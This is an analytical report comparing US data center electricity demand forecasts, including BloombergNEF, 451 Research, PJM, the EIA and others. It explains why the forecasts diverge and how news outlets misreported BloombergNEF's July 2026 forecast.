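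Much of this error may have come from miscounting data centers that were already running. *Data center power demand to triple by 2035* (Gülen, 2025) reports that BloombergNEF's December 2025 outlook put demand at that time at 40 GW, almost the same as the 40.5 GW forecast for the end of the year. If the forecast came from the December edition, it looked only weeks ahead, and developers can't have opened an unexpected 6.5 GW in that time. The new figure of 47 GW is also BloombergNEF's own estimate, and the firm could revise it again.

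In June 2025, 451 Research forecast that data centers would need 58 GW of grid power by the end of the year, and it later put the actual figure at 64.4 GW, 11% higher, S&P Global reported. The error is much larger as a share of the year's growth. Demand rose by 25% in 2025, so it was about 51.5 GW at the end of 2024. Unless 451 Research has revised that starting level, it expected an increase of 6.5 GW, about half the 12.9 GW it later recorded. By September 2025 it had raised its growth forecast for the year to 22%, close to the actual 25%.

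### PJM's accuracy report

PJM has a better test because utilities in its region report the load of many existing data centers. On 29 May 2026, PJM (2026) published a comparison of that load in July 2025 with its January 2025 forecast. According to Boyd (2026) in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, PJM plans to repeat the comparison every May.

PJM breaks its region into zones, which mostly follow the territories of utilities. Only four have published data for July 2025.

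| Zone | Forecast for July 2025 | Reported load | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +12% |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 546 MW | 623 MW | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 MW | 255 MW | −12% |
| These four zones | 7,566 MW | 8,167 MW | +8% |
| Other zones | 169 MW | not published | |

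The totals are sums of PJM's zone figures and match the percentages in its charts. The fairer figure for the error is 8%, nearly all of it from Dominion. Comparing the 8,167 MW of reported load with PJM's 7,735 MW forecast for all zones gives only 6%, but that forecast includes 169 MW in zones with no reported load.

Nine zones have no historical data, and PJM withheld the load in Baltimore Gas & Electric's zone because it belongs to a single customer. Even the Dominion figure lacks data from Rappahannock Electric Cooperative, one of the utilities in the zone. Boyd also warns that the forecasts may include large customers other than data centers. If they do, PJM underestimated data center load by more than 8%.

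PJM's forecast of the summer 2025 peak for its whole region assumed normal weather, and on that basis it was almost exactly right. The forecast was about 154 GW and the actual peak was over 161 GW, the American Public Power Association reported, but PJM's *Summer 2025 Weather Normalized RTO Coincident Peaks* puts the peak at 153.9 GW after adjusting for the heat. The 0.6 GW error for data centers is small compared with the effect of that one hot week in June.

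### 16 GW of capacity and 8 GW of load

BloombergNEF estimates that PJM's region had about 16 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, twice the load that utilities reported in July. The capacity estimate is plausible because it is 34% of BloombergNEF's national total, close to the 35% share that Stover and Patria (2026), in *LAS Meeting*, estimated from two other companies' databases. Stover and Patria work for Charles River Associates, a consultancy that PJM hired to produce an independent data center forecast.

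Most of the gap disappears when the two figures cover the same month and measure the same quantity. Capacity was lower in July than in December, and data centers don't draw all their capacity even at their peak. The calculation below assumes that capacity in PJM grew by 25% over the year, as 451 Research's national figure did. It then applies two ratios of peak load to capacity: the 70% that PJM uses in its forecasts, and the 62% implied by EPRI's figures for Dominion's data centers in 2023.

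| Step | PJM region |
|---|---|
| Installed capacity at the end of 2025 | about 16 GW |
| Installed capacity in July 2025 (derived) | about 14.4 GW |
| Likely peak load in July 2025 (derived) | 9.0–10.1 GW |
| Reported load in July 2025 | 8.2 GW |
| Remaining gap | 0.8–1.9 GW |

Missing data could explain much of the remaining gap. Stover and Patria classify the Allegheny Power and PPL zones as established markets with more than 300 MW each, but PJM has no historical load data for either. PJM's forecast for the two zones in July 2025 was only about 100 MW. Utilities may also leave smaller data centers out of the large-load data they send to PJM.

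New sites may also draw less than 62% of their capacity. Stover and Patria found that large campuses add more megawatts at a time than small ones but take longer to reach full power. In their example, small campuses could reach it by 2028, while large ones started at the same time could take until 2036.

Differences in when data centers reach their peaks matter less. Blackwell (2026), who runs Dominion Energy's data center practice, told PJM that the company's data center customers drew 4 GW at their combined peak in 2025. Blackwell (2025) reported in *Data Center Forecasting* that the company expected to bill them for 4.2 GW of demand that year. If billed demand is close to the sum of the customers' separate peaks, differences in timing lowered the combined peak by only about 5%. Data centers served by electric cooperatives account for the rest of the 5.6 GW in the Dominion zone.

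PJM's data also provide a check on the national estimates for 2025. If the region has 34% of the country's capacity and its data centers draw the same share of their capacity as those elsewhere, 8.2 GW in PJM implies a national peak load of about 24 GW. At a load factor of 85–90%, that is 180 to 190 TWh a year. This is probably too low because PJM's data are incomplete. Each additional gigawatt of load in PJM would raise the national figure by about 22 TWh, so reaching BloombergNEF's 248 TWh would take about 3 GW of unreported load in PJM, slightly more than the calculation above allows.

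Reaching 451 Research's 366 TWh would take about 8 GW, so utilities would have to be missing half of the data center load in PJM. The firm also expects data centers in Virginia to need 16.6 GW in 2026, up 27.7% from an implied 13 GW in 2025. If they used 65% of that 13 GW, their average load would be 8.5 GW. But the reported peak in the Dominion zone, which covers most of Virginia's data centers, was 5.6 GW. 451 Research's gigawatts are therefore probably closer to capacity than to load, and its terawatt-hours look too high.

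### Forecasts over longer periods

All three forecasts for 2025 were too low, by between 8% and 16%, but these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2035 will be. The three forecasts looked no more than about six months ahead. Any data center that opens within six months is already under construction, so the forecaster mainly has to count it and estimate when it will switch on. Smith told a January 2025 conference that forecasts for three or four years ahead can be based on chip orders and construction, while longer ones are "much more speculative". The three errors also come from a single year of unusually fast growth, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

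Researchers have overestimated data center growth before. According to *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* (Shehabi, 2025), US data centers' electricity use doubled between 2001 and 2006, and a 2007 report said it could double again by 2011. The 2007 report put consumption in 2006 at about 61 TWh, but Berkeley Lab later estimated that it was only 58 TWh in 2014.

Efficiency made much of the difference. Shehabi's slides show that in 2007 many data centers used two to three times as much electricity as their computing equipment needed, so overhead was half to two thirds of the total. Companies then moved their servers into large, well-run facilities and could eliminate most of that overhead. Much less remains to be saved this way. Stover and Patria use an average ratio of total to computing electricity of 1.32, from EPRI's data, so eliminating all overhead would save only 24%. More efficient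 chips could still slow growth, but only if owners don't use the savings for more computing.

The next big error was an underestimate. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report predicted that demand would stay flat, according to an anonymous annotated guide, *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*. The lab now estimates that consumption tripled between 2014 and 2023, from 58 to 176 TWh. The report was less wrong than this comparison suggests, because its projections ended in 2020, before the AI boom. But anyone who assumed demand would stay at its 2020 projection of about 73 TWh through 2023 would have been too low by a factor of about 2.4.

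Forecasters have made the same kind of mistake with total electricity demand. The EIA publishes a Retrospective that compares its main projections since 2005 with what happened. In the mid-2000s the agency projected steady growth, but US electricity use barely grew between 2005 and 2019. Because growth compounds, a 2005 forecast of 1.5% a year would have been more than 20% too high by 2019 if demand had stayed flat. PJM's record summer peak, set in 2006, still stood in January 2026, when the grid operator forecast that its peak would grow by 66 GW in ten years.

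These cases show that errors over five or ten years can be several times larger than those for 2025, and that forecasts can be too low as well as too high. They don't show that BloombergNEF's 194 GW is too high. In both data center cases, the researchers had good data on the recent past, but a change in the industry made that past a poor guide. A forecast for 2035 could have the same problem, whether the next change is a cheaper way to run AI models or a new use for them.

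### Delays and cancellations in 2026

Many of the data centers due to open in 2026 are late. By June, developers had begun building only about half of the capacity scheduled for the year, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies, which The Register reported and the Russian trade site ServerNews summarized in *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026). Building a data center usually takes more than two years, so a site where construction hadn't begun by June had almost no chance of opening by December. A month later, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that as much as half of the year's capacity could be delayed, compared with Sightline Climate's earlier estimate of about a third.

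Local opposition is stopping some projects altogether. The available totals are in dollars:

- In 2025, opponents blocked or delayed projects worth at least $156 billion, according to the tracking project Data Center Watch, cited by S&P Global.
- In the first quarter of 2026, developers canceled or delayed $130 billion of projects, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*.
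- In the third quarter of 2026, cancellations doubled and an estimated $64 billion of planned investment came to a halt, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*.

The total for the two quarters of 2026 already exceeds the total for all of 2025. However, the figures may not count the same things, and a delayed project can still open. The figures are also hard to convert into gigawatts, because a data center's announced cost may or may not include its chips.

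Delays and cancellations on this scale don't necessarily mean that forecasts are too high. In 2025, opponents held up at least $156 billion of projects, and capacity still grew faster than BloombergNEF and 451 Research had expected. Developers announce far more capacity than forecasters expect them to build. BloombergNEF also makes its own estimates of when sites will open, so a site can miss its developer's deadline and still open when the firm expected.

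The evidence from 2026 gives more reason to doubt short-term forecasts than forecasts for 2030. BloombergNEF expects capacity to grow by about 14 GW a year up to 2030. If half of each year's new capacity opened a year later than expected, the total in 2030 would be about 111 GW, only 6% below the firm's forecast of 118 GW. If developers canceled that half instead, the total would be about 83 GW. Few of the 2026 reports separate delayed projects from canceled ones, the distinction that matters most for the 2030 figure.

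## Why the forecasts differ

Carter and colleagues compared projections from 11 organizations and found that the lowest and highest forecasts of US data center demand in 2030 differ by more than the electricity California and Florida use together today. They attribute part of the gap to forecasts based on connection requests, which overestimate demand, and note that newer estimates tend to be higher. The World Resources Institute found projections for 2030 between 200 TWh and more than 1,050 TWh, with the highest from Boston Consulting Group. US data centers probably passed 200 TWh in 2025, so the lowest projection is already out of date.

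### The forecasts in common units

The table applies the same conversions to every national forecast:

- Capacity becomes energy at 60% utilization, roughly what BloombergNEF's figures imply for 2025. Forecasts that give only an increase in capacity start from BloombergNEF's 47 GW.
- The utilities' increase in peak load becomes energy at the 82% load factor that Dominion reported, on top of 248 TWh in 2025.
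- The EIA's server figures rise to whole data centers on the assumption that servers use 60% of a site's electricity.
- Electricity use outside data centers grows by 1% a year, about its pace in 2025. It reaches 4,150 TWh in 2030 and 4,360 TWh in 2035. The national total is that amount plus each forecaster's own figure for data centers.

The last rule starts from the EIA's 2025 national total of 4,195 TWh, as reported by the Arizona Daily Star, minus 248 TWh for data centers. McKinsey's figure comes from a chart that the law firm White & Case (2025) reproduced. In the last two columns, "d" marks a derived value.

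| Forecast and date | Method | Published figure | Scope | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, April 2026 | Energy-system model | 446–818 TWh in 2050 | Servers only | 230–420 TWh (d), 5–9% (d) | 320–650 TWh (d), 7–13% (d) |
| IEA, April 2025 | Server shipments | 425 TWh in 2030 | Whole sites | 425 TWh, 9% (d) | – |
| JLL, January 2026 | Market outlook | 200 GW worldwide in 2030 | Capacity | 470 TWh (d), 10% (d) | – |
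| McKinsey, August 2025 | Not stated | 11.7% of demand in 2030 | Not stated | 550 TWh (d), 12% | – |
| EPRI, February 2026 | Project list | 380–790 TWh in 2030 | Whole sites, crypto mines, on-site power | 380–790 TWh, 8–16% (d) | – |
| Rhodium, April 2026 | Assumed growth rates | 10–14% of generation in 2030, 12–18% in 2035 | All data centers | 460–680 TWh (d), 10–14% | 590–960 TWh (d), 12–18% |
| BloombergNEF base case, July 2026 | Project list | 118 GW in 2030, 194 GW in 2035 | Whole sites, on-site power | 620 TWh (d), 13% (d) | 1,020 TWh (d), 19% (d) |
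| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | Server shipments | 649 TWh in 2030 (521–843) | Whole sites, no crypto mines | 649 TWh, 14% (d) | – |
| 451 Research, by January 2026 | Market tracking | 728 TWh in 2030 | Includes crypto mines | 728 TWh, 15% (d) | – |
| S&P Global, June 2026 | Market tracking | 152 GW in 2030 | Capacity | 800 TWh (d), 16% (d) | – |
| BloombergNEF AI-chip scenario, July 2026 | Chip sales | 42 GW above the base case in 2030 | Capacity | 840 TWh (d), 17% (d) | – |
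| Utilities, November 2025 | Planners' forecasts, added up | 90 GW more peak load by 2030 | Grid load | 890 TWh (d), 18% (d) | – |
| Bank of America, July 2026 | Chip sales | 125 GW more load in five years | AI chips and cooling | 900 TWh (d), 18% (d) | – |
| 451 Research, April 2026 | Market tracking | 183 GW in 2030 | Grid power, crypto mines | 960 TWh (d), 19% (d) | – |
| S&P Global, August 2026 | "House view" | 700 TWh in 2035 (400 to over 1,000) | Possibly growth only | – | 700 TWh, 14% (d) |
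| Utilities, March 2026 | S&P Global's survey | 1,350 TWh in 2035 | Utilities' data center forecasts | – | 1,350 TWh, 24% (d) |

The table leaves out Epoch AI's 100 GW figure, which covers only AI data centers. It also treats Rhodium's shares of generation as shares of consumption, which makes the terawatt-hours shown for Rhodium slightly too low.

Even after conversion, the 2030 figures range from 380 to 960 TWh, excluding the EIA's cases, which aren't predictions. But conversion does correct some misleading comparisons. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab forecast slightly more data center electricity use in 2030 than BloombergNEF's capacity implies, yet their published share is lower (11.8% versus 12%) because their national total includes much faster growth in other consumption than the table's.

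### Which projects count

A single firm's forecast can change as much in a year as different firms' forecasts differ today. BloombergNEF raised its 2035 forecast by 116 GW between April 2025 and July 2026, which equals 610 TWh a year at 60% utilization. 451 Research raised its 2030 forecast by 66 GW in the ten months to April 2026, about the same as the current gap between its forecast and BloombergNEF's.

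A firm's forecast can also shift quickly relative to those of its peers. Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) called BloombergNEF's December forecast "pretty conservative" compared with those of Goldman Sachs, Boston Consulting Group, McKinsey and others. BloombergNEF's July 2026 forecast gave a 12% share for 2030, slightly above the 11.7% McKinsey published in August 2025.

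Forecasts differ partly because later ones can include more projects. The IEA, which bases its global forecast on shipments, barely changed it in a year.

Forecasters also have to decide how many of the listed projects developers will finish. EPRI's range of 380 to 790 TWh comes entirely from different answers to that question, including how soon the sites open. The evidence on completion is inconsistent:

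- Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that 51% of the giant projects proposed between 2021 and 2024 will probably be smaller than planned or never open. Developers had canceled only 3%. The other 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled.
- Around 19% of data center power requests never materialize, according to a Capgemini study that TechInformed reported.

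The two figures are compatible because a stalled or shrunken project can still use some power. But the 19% looks low compared with the more than half of prospective demand that Ohio Power lost.

If a quarter of the 147 GW that BloombergNEF expects developers to add by 2035 failed, capacity in that year would be:

47 + 75% × 147 = 157 GW

At 60% utilization, that capacity would use about 830 TWh, or 16% of US electricity. If half of the additions failed, capacity would be about 121 GW, close to what BloombergNEF expects in 2030. Any such failures would be in addition to those the firm has already allowed for.

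Uptime's finding is a more serious problem for forecasts of 2030 than for forecasts of 2035. Stalled projects have years to recover before 2035, and few projects have been canceled so far.

### How hard data centers use their capacity

The same 194 GW can imply very different amounts of electricity.

| Utilization in 2035 | Annual consumption (derived) | Share of US electricity (derived) |
|---|---|---|
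| 50% | 850 TWh | 16% |
| 60% | 1,020 TWh | 19% |
| 80% | 1,360 TWh | 24% |

Uptime Institute tested the same assumption on its list of giant projects. The projects would use about 530 TWh a year at 50% utilization and 850 TWh at 80%.

BloombergNEF appears to assume utilization of nearly 70% for AI data centers. ITdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power* reports that data centers worldwide could use an additional 1,935 TWh by 2033. If the 325 GW of new capacity in BloombergNEF's AI-chip scenario would use that electricity, its utilization would be 68%, close to the 69% that the firm forecast for all US data centers in December 2025.

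Measurements of existing sites suggest lower utilization. Few sources publish utilization directly, but multiplying the load factor by peak load as a share of capacity gives an estimate.

| Evidence | Peak load ÷ capacity | Load factor | Utilization (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT region, 2025 | – | – | 28% |
| PJM region, July 2025 | 57% | 82% | 47% |
| Dominion, Virginia, 2023–2024 | 62% | 82% | 51% |
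| California planning assumptions | 67% | 85–90% | 57–60% |

All of these figures are approximate. The Texas figure includes many crypto mines and half-filled new sites. The PJM figure divides reported load, which is incomplete, by BloombergNEF's capacity estimate, adjusted to July. It also uses Dominion's load factor. The Dominion figure may be too high, because EPRI's capacity figures usually exclude cooling, while the metered load includes it.

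Britain has better data. Computer Weekly describes a dataset from UKPN, which distributes power in London and the surrounding regions. The dataset compares half-hourly meter readings from 96 data centers, from the start of 2023 to April 2026, with the maximum capacity each customer has booked. A similar dataset for the United States would remove much of the guesswork.

Current evidence best supports a utilization range of 50% to 60% for established sites. If other consumption grows by 1% a year, BloombergNEF's 20% share for 2035 requires about 64% utilization, which is higher than most of this evidence suggests for data centers today.

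There are good reasons to expect utilization to rise somewhat. Smith and colleagues report that the industry is trying to use more of its connection capacity through better power systems and demand management. Slower percentage growth would also help, because new sites would make up less of the total. If each site takes three years to fill at a steady rate and 14 GW opens each year, unfilled space would equal about 18% of capacity in 2030. With 15 GW opening each year, it would equal about 12% in 2035. That change alone would raise utilization from 60% to about 64%.

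AI's effect on utilization is less clear. BloombergNEF expects AI to raise it, but Smith and colleagues expect training's share of AI servers' power draw to fall from about 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030. Training keeps servers much busier than answering users' requests does, so a larger share of AI could leave utilization flat or lower it.

### Construction, power supply and chip efficiency

Forecasts that account for shortages of power and equipment tend to be lower. The IEA's forecast of 425 TWh in 2030 and BloombergNEF's base case of 620 TWh both do this. Berkeley Lab, Bank of America and BloombergNEF's AI-chip scenario don't limit growth to the power available, and they range from 649 to 900 TWh.

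Consumption in 2035 would be about 250 TWh lower without the 48 GW of on-site gas that BloombergNEF's base case requires. Cutting yearly grid connections from 10 GW to the 7.1 GW record that Tom's Hardware reported would lower it by another 150 TWh. Delaying every project by one year would lower it by about 80 TWh.

Wilson and colleagues also warn that market analysts may not clearly separate the load they expect in 2030 from the capacity due to be in service by then. A site that opens in December 2030 counts fully toward that capacity but adds almost nothing to that year's electricity consumption.

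Chip efficiency explains little of the difference between current forecasts, because few forecasts for 2030 include a reduction in demand from it. Smith and colleagues' data supplier expects the supply of silicon to limit chip production, and a chip's power use rises with its silicon area. If so, more efficient chips would do more computing with the same electricity. The EIA's baseline includes extra efficiency gains, but only after 2040.

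Efficiency gains could make all the forecasts too high. According to the World Resources Institute, such gains kept global data center electricity use roughly flat from 2010 to 2018.

### Growth in everyone else's demand

The next calculation holds data centers at 1,020 TWh in 2035 and varies only the growth of other consumption.

| Annual growth outside data centers | Other consumption in 2035 (derived) | Data centers' share (derived) |
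|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,950 TWh | 20.5% |
| 1% | 4,360 TWh | 19.0% |
| 2% | 4,810 TWh | 17.5% |
| 3.6% | 5,620 TWh | 15.4% |

Berkeley Lab's published share is based on the highest growth rate. Utilities' forecasts imply growth of about 3.5% a year to 2030, if data centers account for 646 TWh of the increase that Wilson and colleagues found. Both rates come from the planners who supply the grid's official forecasts, so they aren't independent. Growth near 1% a year fits recent experience better, though electric cars and new factories could raise it.

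### Ranking the causes

Each row below changes one thing in BloombergNEF's forecast and leaves the rest alone. The starting point is 1,020 TWh in 2035.

| Cause | Change tested | Effect in 2035 (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | April 2025 forecast of 78 GW | −610 TWh |
| Scope | Servers only | −410 TWh |
| Utilization | 50% or 80% | −170 or +340 TWh |
| Construction and connection | No new on-site gas, 10 GW a year from the grid | −250 TWh |
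| Projects completed | A quarter of additions fail | −190 TWh |
| Starting level | 6.5 GW less at the end of 2025 | −30 TWh |

The ranking of causes depends partly on how large a change each test makes. Project completion ranks low because its test removes only a quarter of the additions. EPRI's low and high scenarios differ by 410 TWh as early as 2030. Completion and publication date overlap because both determine how many projects a forecast includes, and together they are the largest cause of the spread between forecasts.

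The forecasts also differ in scope, which is the easiest difference to correct for. Excluding on-site generation from a grid load forecast could lower it by about 250 TWh. Whether a forecast counts crypto mines matters much less because they use little electricity.

Utilization is the third source of difference between forecasts made in gigawatts, but it doesn't affect those that start in terawatt-hours. For forecasts based on server shipments, the equivalent uncertainty is how hard the servers work and how much power they draw when idle. Berkeley Lab's higher assumptions for these add 133 TWh to its 2030 forecast.

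The starting level has a small effect on a forecast built from a project list, which adds new sites to existing ones. It matters more in a model that applies a growth rate, because a base that is 16% too low makes every later year 16% too low.

### BloombergNEF and the EIA

BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 is about 4.3 times the roughly 240 TWh in the EIA's high case. Three differences multiply to give that ratio:

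- BloombergNEF counts whole data centers and the EIA counts servers, a factor of 1.7.
- BloombergNEF starts from more electricity use in 2025, a factor of 1.4.
- BloombergNEF expects faster growth after that, a factor of 1.8.

On a logarithmic scale, differences in definition account for about 35% of the gap, starting level for 25% and growth for 40%. This split uses ratios because a split in terawatt-hours depends on the order in which the three differences are applied, and can put definition's share anywhere from a fifth to about half.

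The factor of 1.4 comes mostly from old data, so the forecasts differ mainly in the growth they project. In its longer projections, the EIA expects servers and electric vehicles together to account for 10% to 25% of US electricity demand in 2050, while BloombergNEF expects data centers alone to reach 20% by 2035.

### BloombergNEF and 451 Research

BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 is 65 GW lower than 451 Research's. Their figures for 2025 already differ by 17 GW, and since both cover existing data centers, that part of the gap must come from definitions or counting. The effect that BloombergNEF attributes to limits on energy supply is large enough to account for most of the remaining 48 GW.

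| Step | Capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|
| BloombergNEF's base case | 118 GW |
| BloombergNEF's AI-chip scenario, without energy limits | 160 GW |
| The same scenario plus the 17 GW difference in 2025 | 177 GW (derived) |
| 451 Research | 183 GW |

By this estimate, definitions and counting explain about a quarter of the gap, and energy limits nearly two thirds. The remaining 6 GW has no obvious cause. The close fit may be partly luck, because the 17 GW difference could grow with the market, and the AI-chip scenario models only AI servers. Still, the fit supports reading 451 Research's figure as the power that data center owners will want, and BloombergNEF's as the capacity they will manage to build.

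Measured in energy, the two firms forecast nearly the same increase. S&P Global gives 451 Research's base forecast as 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030, an increase of 362 TWh. BloombergNEF's figures imply an increase of about 372 TWh, from 248 to 620 TWh. The 108 TWh gap between the forecasts for 2030 therefore comes entirely from the 118 TWh gap between their figures for 2025.

Scope may explain some of that earlier gap. According to Grama, energy figures typically include crypto mines and data centers that ordinary companies run for themselves. The agreement on growth may be temporary, since 451 Research made its energy forecast before raising its power forecast to 183 GW. An updated energy forecast would probably be higher.

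## How the press reported the forecast in July and August 2026

Most people learned of BloombergNEF's forecast from news stories. The 20% figure for data centers' share of national electricity also comes from those stories, because BloombergNEF's public summary does not give that share. The figure is still reliable, because Latitude Media, which interviewed one of the report's co-authors, printed the same share as outlets that followed Bloomberg's own story.

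### How the story spread

Bloomberg, which owns BloombergNEF, published its story on 21 July, the day the report came out. 卜 covered the forecast for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *AI数据中心电力需求激增，美国2035年或消耗全国20%用电量*, published shortly after eight that morning in New York. Another Chinese financial site, 中财网, published *AI驱动下2035年美数据中心将用全国20%电力* (2026) about a minute later. Both articles reported a 19 GW supply shortfall that isn't in BloombergNEF's summary, so they probably drew on Bloomberg. 卜 also quoted the report's co-author Lloyd Arnold as saying that one in five units of US electricity will go to data centers, a remark Tom's Hardware credits to an interview with Bloomberg.

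TechCrunch published another widely copied story the same day. Reports that follow it share distinctive details, including a total of "nearly 200 GW" and a 34% share of PJM's electricity going to data centers. These reports include ITdaily's article and three in Chinese: IT之家's *彭博预计到2035年，美国数据中心用电量将增至目前4倍* (2026), 钟's *数据中心用电量预计2035年翻四倍* (2026), and 中财网's *数据中心用电2035年激增4倍占美电力五分之一* (2026). TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) and the Tom's Hardware article combined material from Bloomberg and TechCrunch.

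Some outlets introduced errors when they rewrote stories that were already rewrites. 金融界's *AI驱动美国数据中心电力需求飙升，2035年或占全美用电量20%* (2026) ends with a notice that AI generated the text from third-party data. It appeared less than two hours after 卜's story and opens with almost the same sentence. 卜 wrote that data centers' share of US electricity use would more than triple, from 5.9% to 20%. The AI-generated version omits the 20% from that passage, so the tripling seems to describe a rise from 5.9% to 12%.

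Taiwan's TechNews 科技新報 attributed a 15-month comparison to BloombergNEF in *美國資料中心需求上修至 194 GW，2035 年將占全國 20% 用電* (2026). The firm's summary has no such comparison, but Tom's Hardware had published one the day before.

Three outlets besides Bloomberg clearly did their own reporting, which matters because a dozen sites printing the same number may all have taken it from one story. Latitude Media interviewed co-author Mark Daly. Utility Dive covered a BloombergNEF briefing on 22 July, as did Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, a skeptical column by Dan Gearino.

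### Eight reports compared

The table includes one more trade report, Krawczyk's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem*, from Canary Media's weekly newsletter.

| Report (July 2026) | What the 194 GW measures | Power supply | Other forecasts | Main caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude Media, 21 July | Power capacity | 124 GW of on-site gas announced, little of it under construction | None | Build rates may be too generous; many first-time developers |
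| 卜, 21 July | Electricity demand | Record of 71 GW connected in a year; 19 GW shortfall | None | Local bans, slow grid connections |
| Tom's Hardware, 22 July | Usage and demand | Record of 7.1 GW; 19 GW shortfall | EPRI and S&P have raised theirs | Speculative projects, delays |
| TechSpot, 22 July | Power required | Grid already struggling | None | An AI bust is possible but unlikely |
| IT之家, 22 July | Capacity | Congestion in PJM | Forecasts keep rising | The figures may be too low |
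| Inside Climate News, 23 July | Electricity demand | Long waits for grid connections | 100 GW gap between forecasters | AI revenue, public opposition, power supply |
| Krawczyk, same week | Consumption | Record of 7 GW; 19 GW shortfall | None | More efficient chips, an AI slowdown |
| Utility Dive, 28 July | Demand and installed capacity | 230 GW of new generation needed, 93 GW expected from utilities | 100 GW range; S&P above 180 GW | Second scenario; low forecast for 2025 |

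All eight appeared before Texas ordered its audit of data centers on 3 August, so none could take it into account.

### From capacity to usage

Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that data centers would use 20% of US power and that usage would "rocket to 194 gigawatts". The two figures are inconsistent if 194 GW is the data centers' average draw. A constant draw of 194 GW would use 1,699 TWh a year, or about 28% of US electricity if other consumption grows by 1% a year. A 20% share implies 1,000 to 1,140 TWh a year, which is an average draw of 114 to 130 GW.

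One news report also treated data center capacity as if it were in constant use, saying that data centers would need the equivalent of nearly 200 nuclear plants. A 1 GW reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 TWh a year, so roughly 125 to 145 reactors could generate the electricity needed.

Other reporters wrote as if the forecast were a maximum. Krawczyk wrote that data centers would consume "as much as" 194 GW, and Oladimeji (2026) wrote in *US Data Center Power Demand Could Reach 194GW by 2035* that they could need "up to" that amount. But 194 GW is the figure from BloombergNEF's main scenario, and the firm's upper bound comes from the separate scenario based on AI chip sales.

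BloombergNEF contributed to the confusion between capacity and demand. In December 2025 it called its 106 GW forecast "power demand". At the July briefing, its analyst Nathalie Limandibhratha said US "demand" was almost 50 GW in 2025, which is close to installed capacity. Utility Dive also mixed the two measures when it compared a forecast of 7.4 GW of "capacity" in Texas with "actual demand" of 8.9 GW.

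The wording matters because measured load is much lower than capacity, at roughly half of capacity in PJM's region and less than a third in Texas.

### Shares, multiples and AI

Several headlines attributed the whole 20% to AI. ITdaily's headline attributed it to "AI data centers", 钟's to AI computing, and *AI Could Consume 20% of U.S. Electricity by 2035, BloombergNEF Reports* to AI itself. The text of all three articles correctly gave 20% as the share for all data centers.

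AI would use about 10% of US electricity, or roughly half of what data centers use. The exact proportion is unclear. BloombergNEF expects in its summary that AI will take up more than half of US data center capacity, while Tom's Hardware and the reports based on TechCrunch put it at about half or nearly half. The figures may be for different years. AI's share of electricity could also be higher than its share of capacity, since BloombergNEF expects AI work to keep equipment busier.

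Outlets also described the regional shares differently. Tom's Hardware reported that data centers would take 34% of PJM's electricity and 22% of ERCOT's. IT之家 wrote that Texas would have to devote 22% of its generating capacity to them, which is a different quantity. TechSpot attributed the forecast to PJM instead of BloombergNEF, writing that the grid operator expected more than a third of its capacity to go to data centers.

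Press reports also differed on the growth multiple. IT之家 reported that data centers' electricity use would rise to four times its current level, which fits the growth in capacity from 47 to 194 GW. 钟 wrote that it would grow by four times, which literally means a rise to five times today's level. If capacity also rose to five times its current level, it would reach about 235 GW. TechCrunch's "4x more electricity" can be read either way.

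Press coverage also misstated a cost figure unrelated to the forecast. According to 金融界, PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest capacity auction to data centers. 钟 instead reported the 38% as data centers' share of the load in the auction.

### Figures from two scenarios

The reports based on TechCrunch's coverage mixed figures from BloombergNEF's two scenarios without mentioning that there were two. They put the base case's 2035 figure, given as 194 GW or "nearly 200 GW", next to a 64% US share of the world's AI chips in 2033. The 64% matches the AI-chip scenario, in which 207 of 325 GW of new capacity is in the United States.

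IT之家 also made the US forecast look like a world total by writing that data centers would grow to nearly 200 GW and that most would still be in the United States.

Press reports differ on whether 1,935 TWh is the total electricity use of data centers worldwide or an increase in it. TechSpot gave it as the amount all data centers could require, while ITdaily, IT之家, 钟 and 中财网 gave it as additional demand by 2033. All five drew on TechCrunch, so the four-to-one majority is weak evidence, but TechSpot also left out the year, which suggests it is more likely to have shortened the original.

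The 1,935 TWh figure for 2033 is better read as an increase in annual consumption than as a total, because 325 GW of new capacity would use about that much electricity at the utilization BloombergNEF has assumed for US data centers. The size of the figure alone is consistent with either reading. In November, BloombergNEF forecast a world total of 2,354 TWh in 2035, about four times today's consumption, and a total of 1,935 TWh in 2033 would fit that path. An increase of 1,935 TWh would bring the total to roughly 2,500 TWh in 2033, above the November forecast, as one would expect from a scenario meant as an upper bound.

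Utility Dive was the only one of the eight outlets to explain the AI-chip scenario, although it mistook the capacity added since 2023 for total demand.

### 7.1, 10 and 71 GW

Press reports and BloombergNEF's summary differ on the most data center capacity the US grid has connected in one year. Tom's Hardware and 中财网 reported 7.1 GW, which Krawczyk rounded to 7 GW. All three reported that this pace would leave a 19 GW shortfall in 2035. BloombergNEF's summary gives the record as 10 GW. It includes the 48 GW of on-site gas needed to meet the forecast but no shortfall figure. The 10 GW and 48 GW figures were in the summary by 29 July.

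卜's record of 71 GW a year is certainly wrong. US data centers had a combined capacity of only 47 GW at the end of 2025. Connecting 71 GW a year would add 710 GW in a decade, which would rule out the 19 GW shortfall that 卜 reported in the next sentence. The figure may be missing a decimal point, or it may be the total for ten years of connections at 7.1 GW a year.

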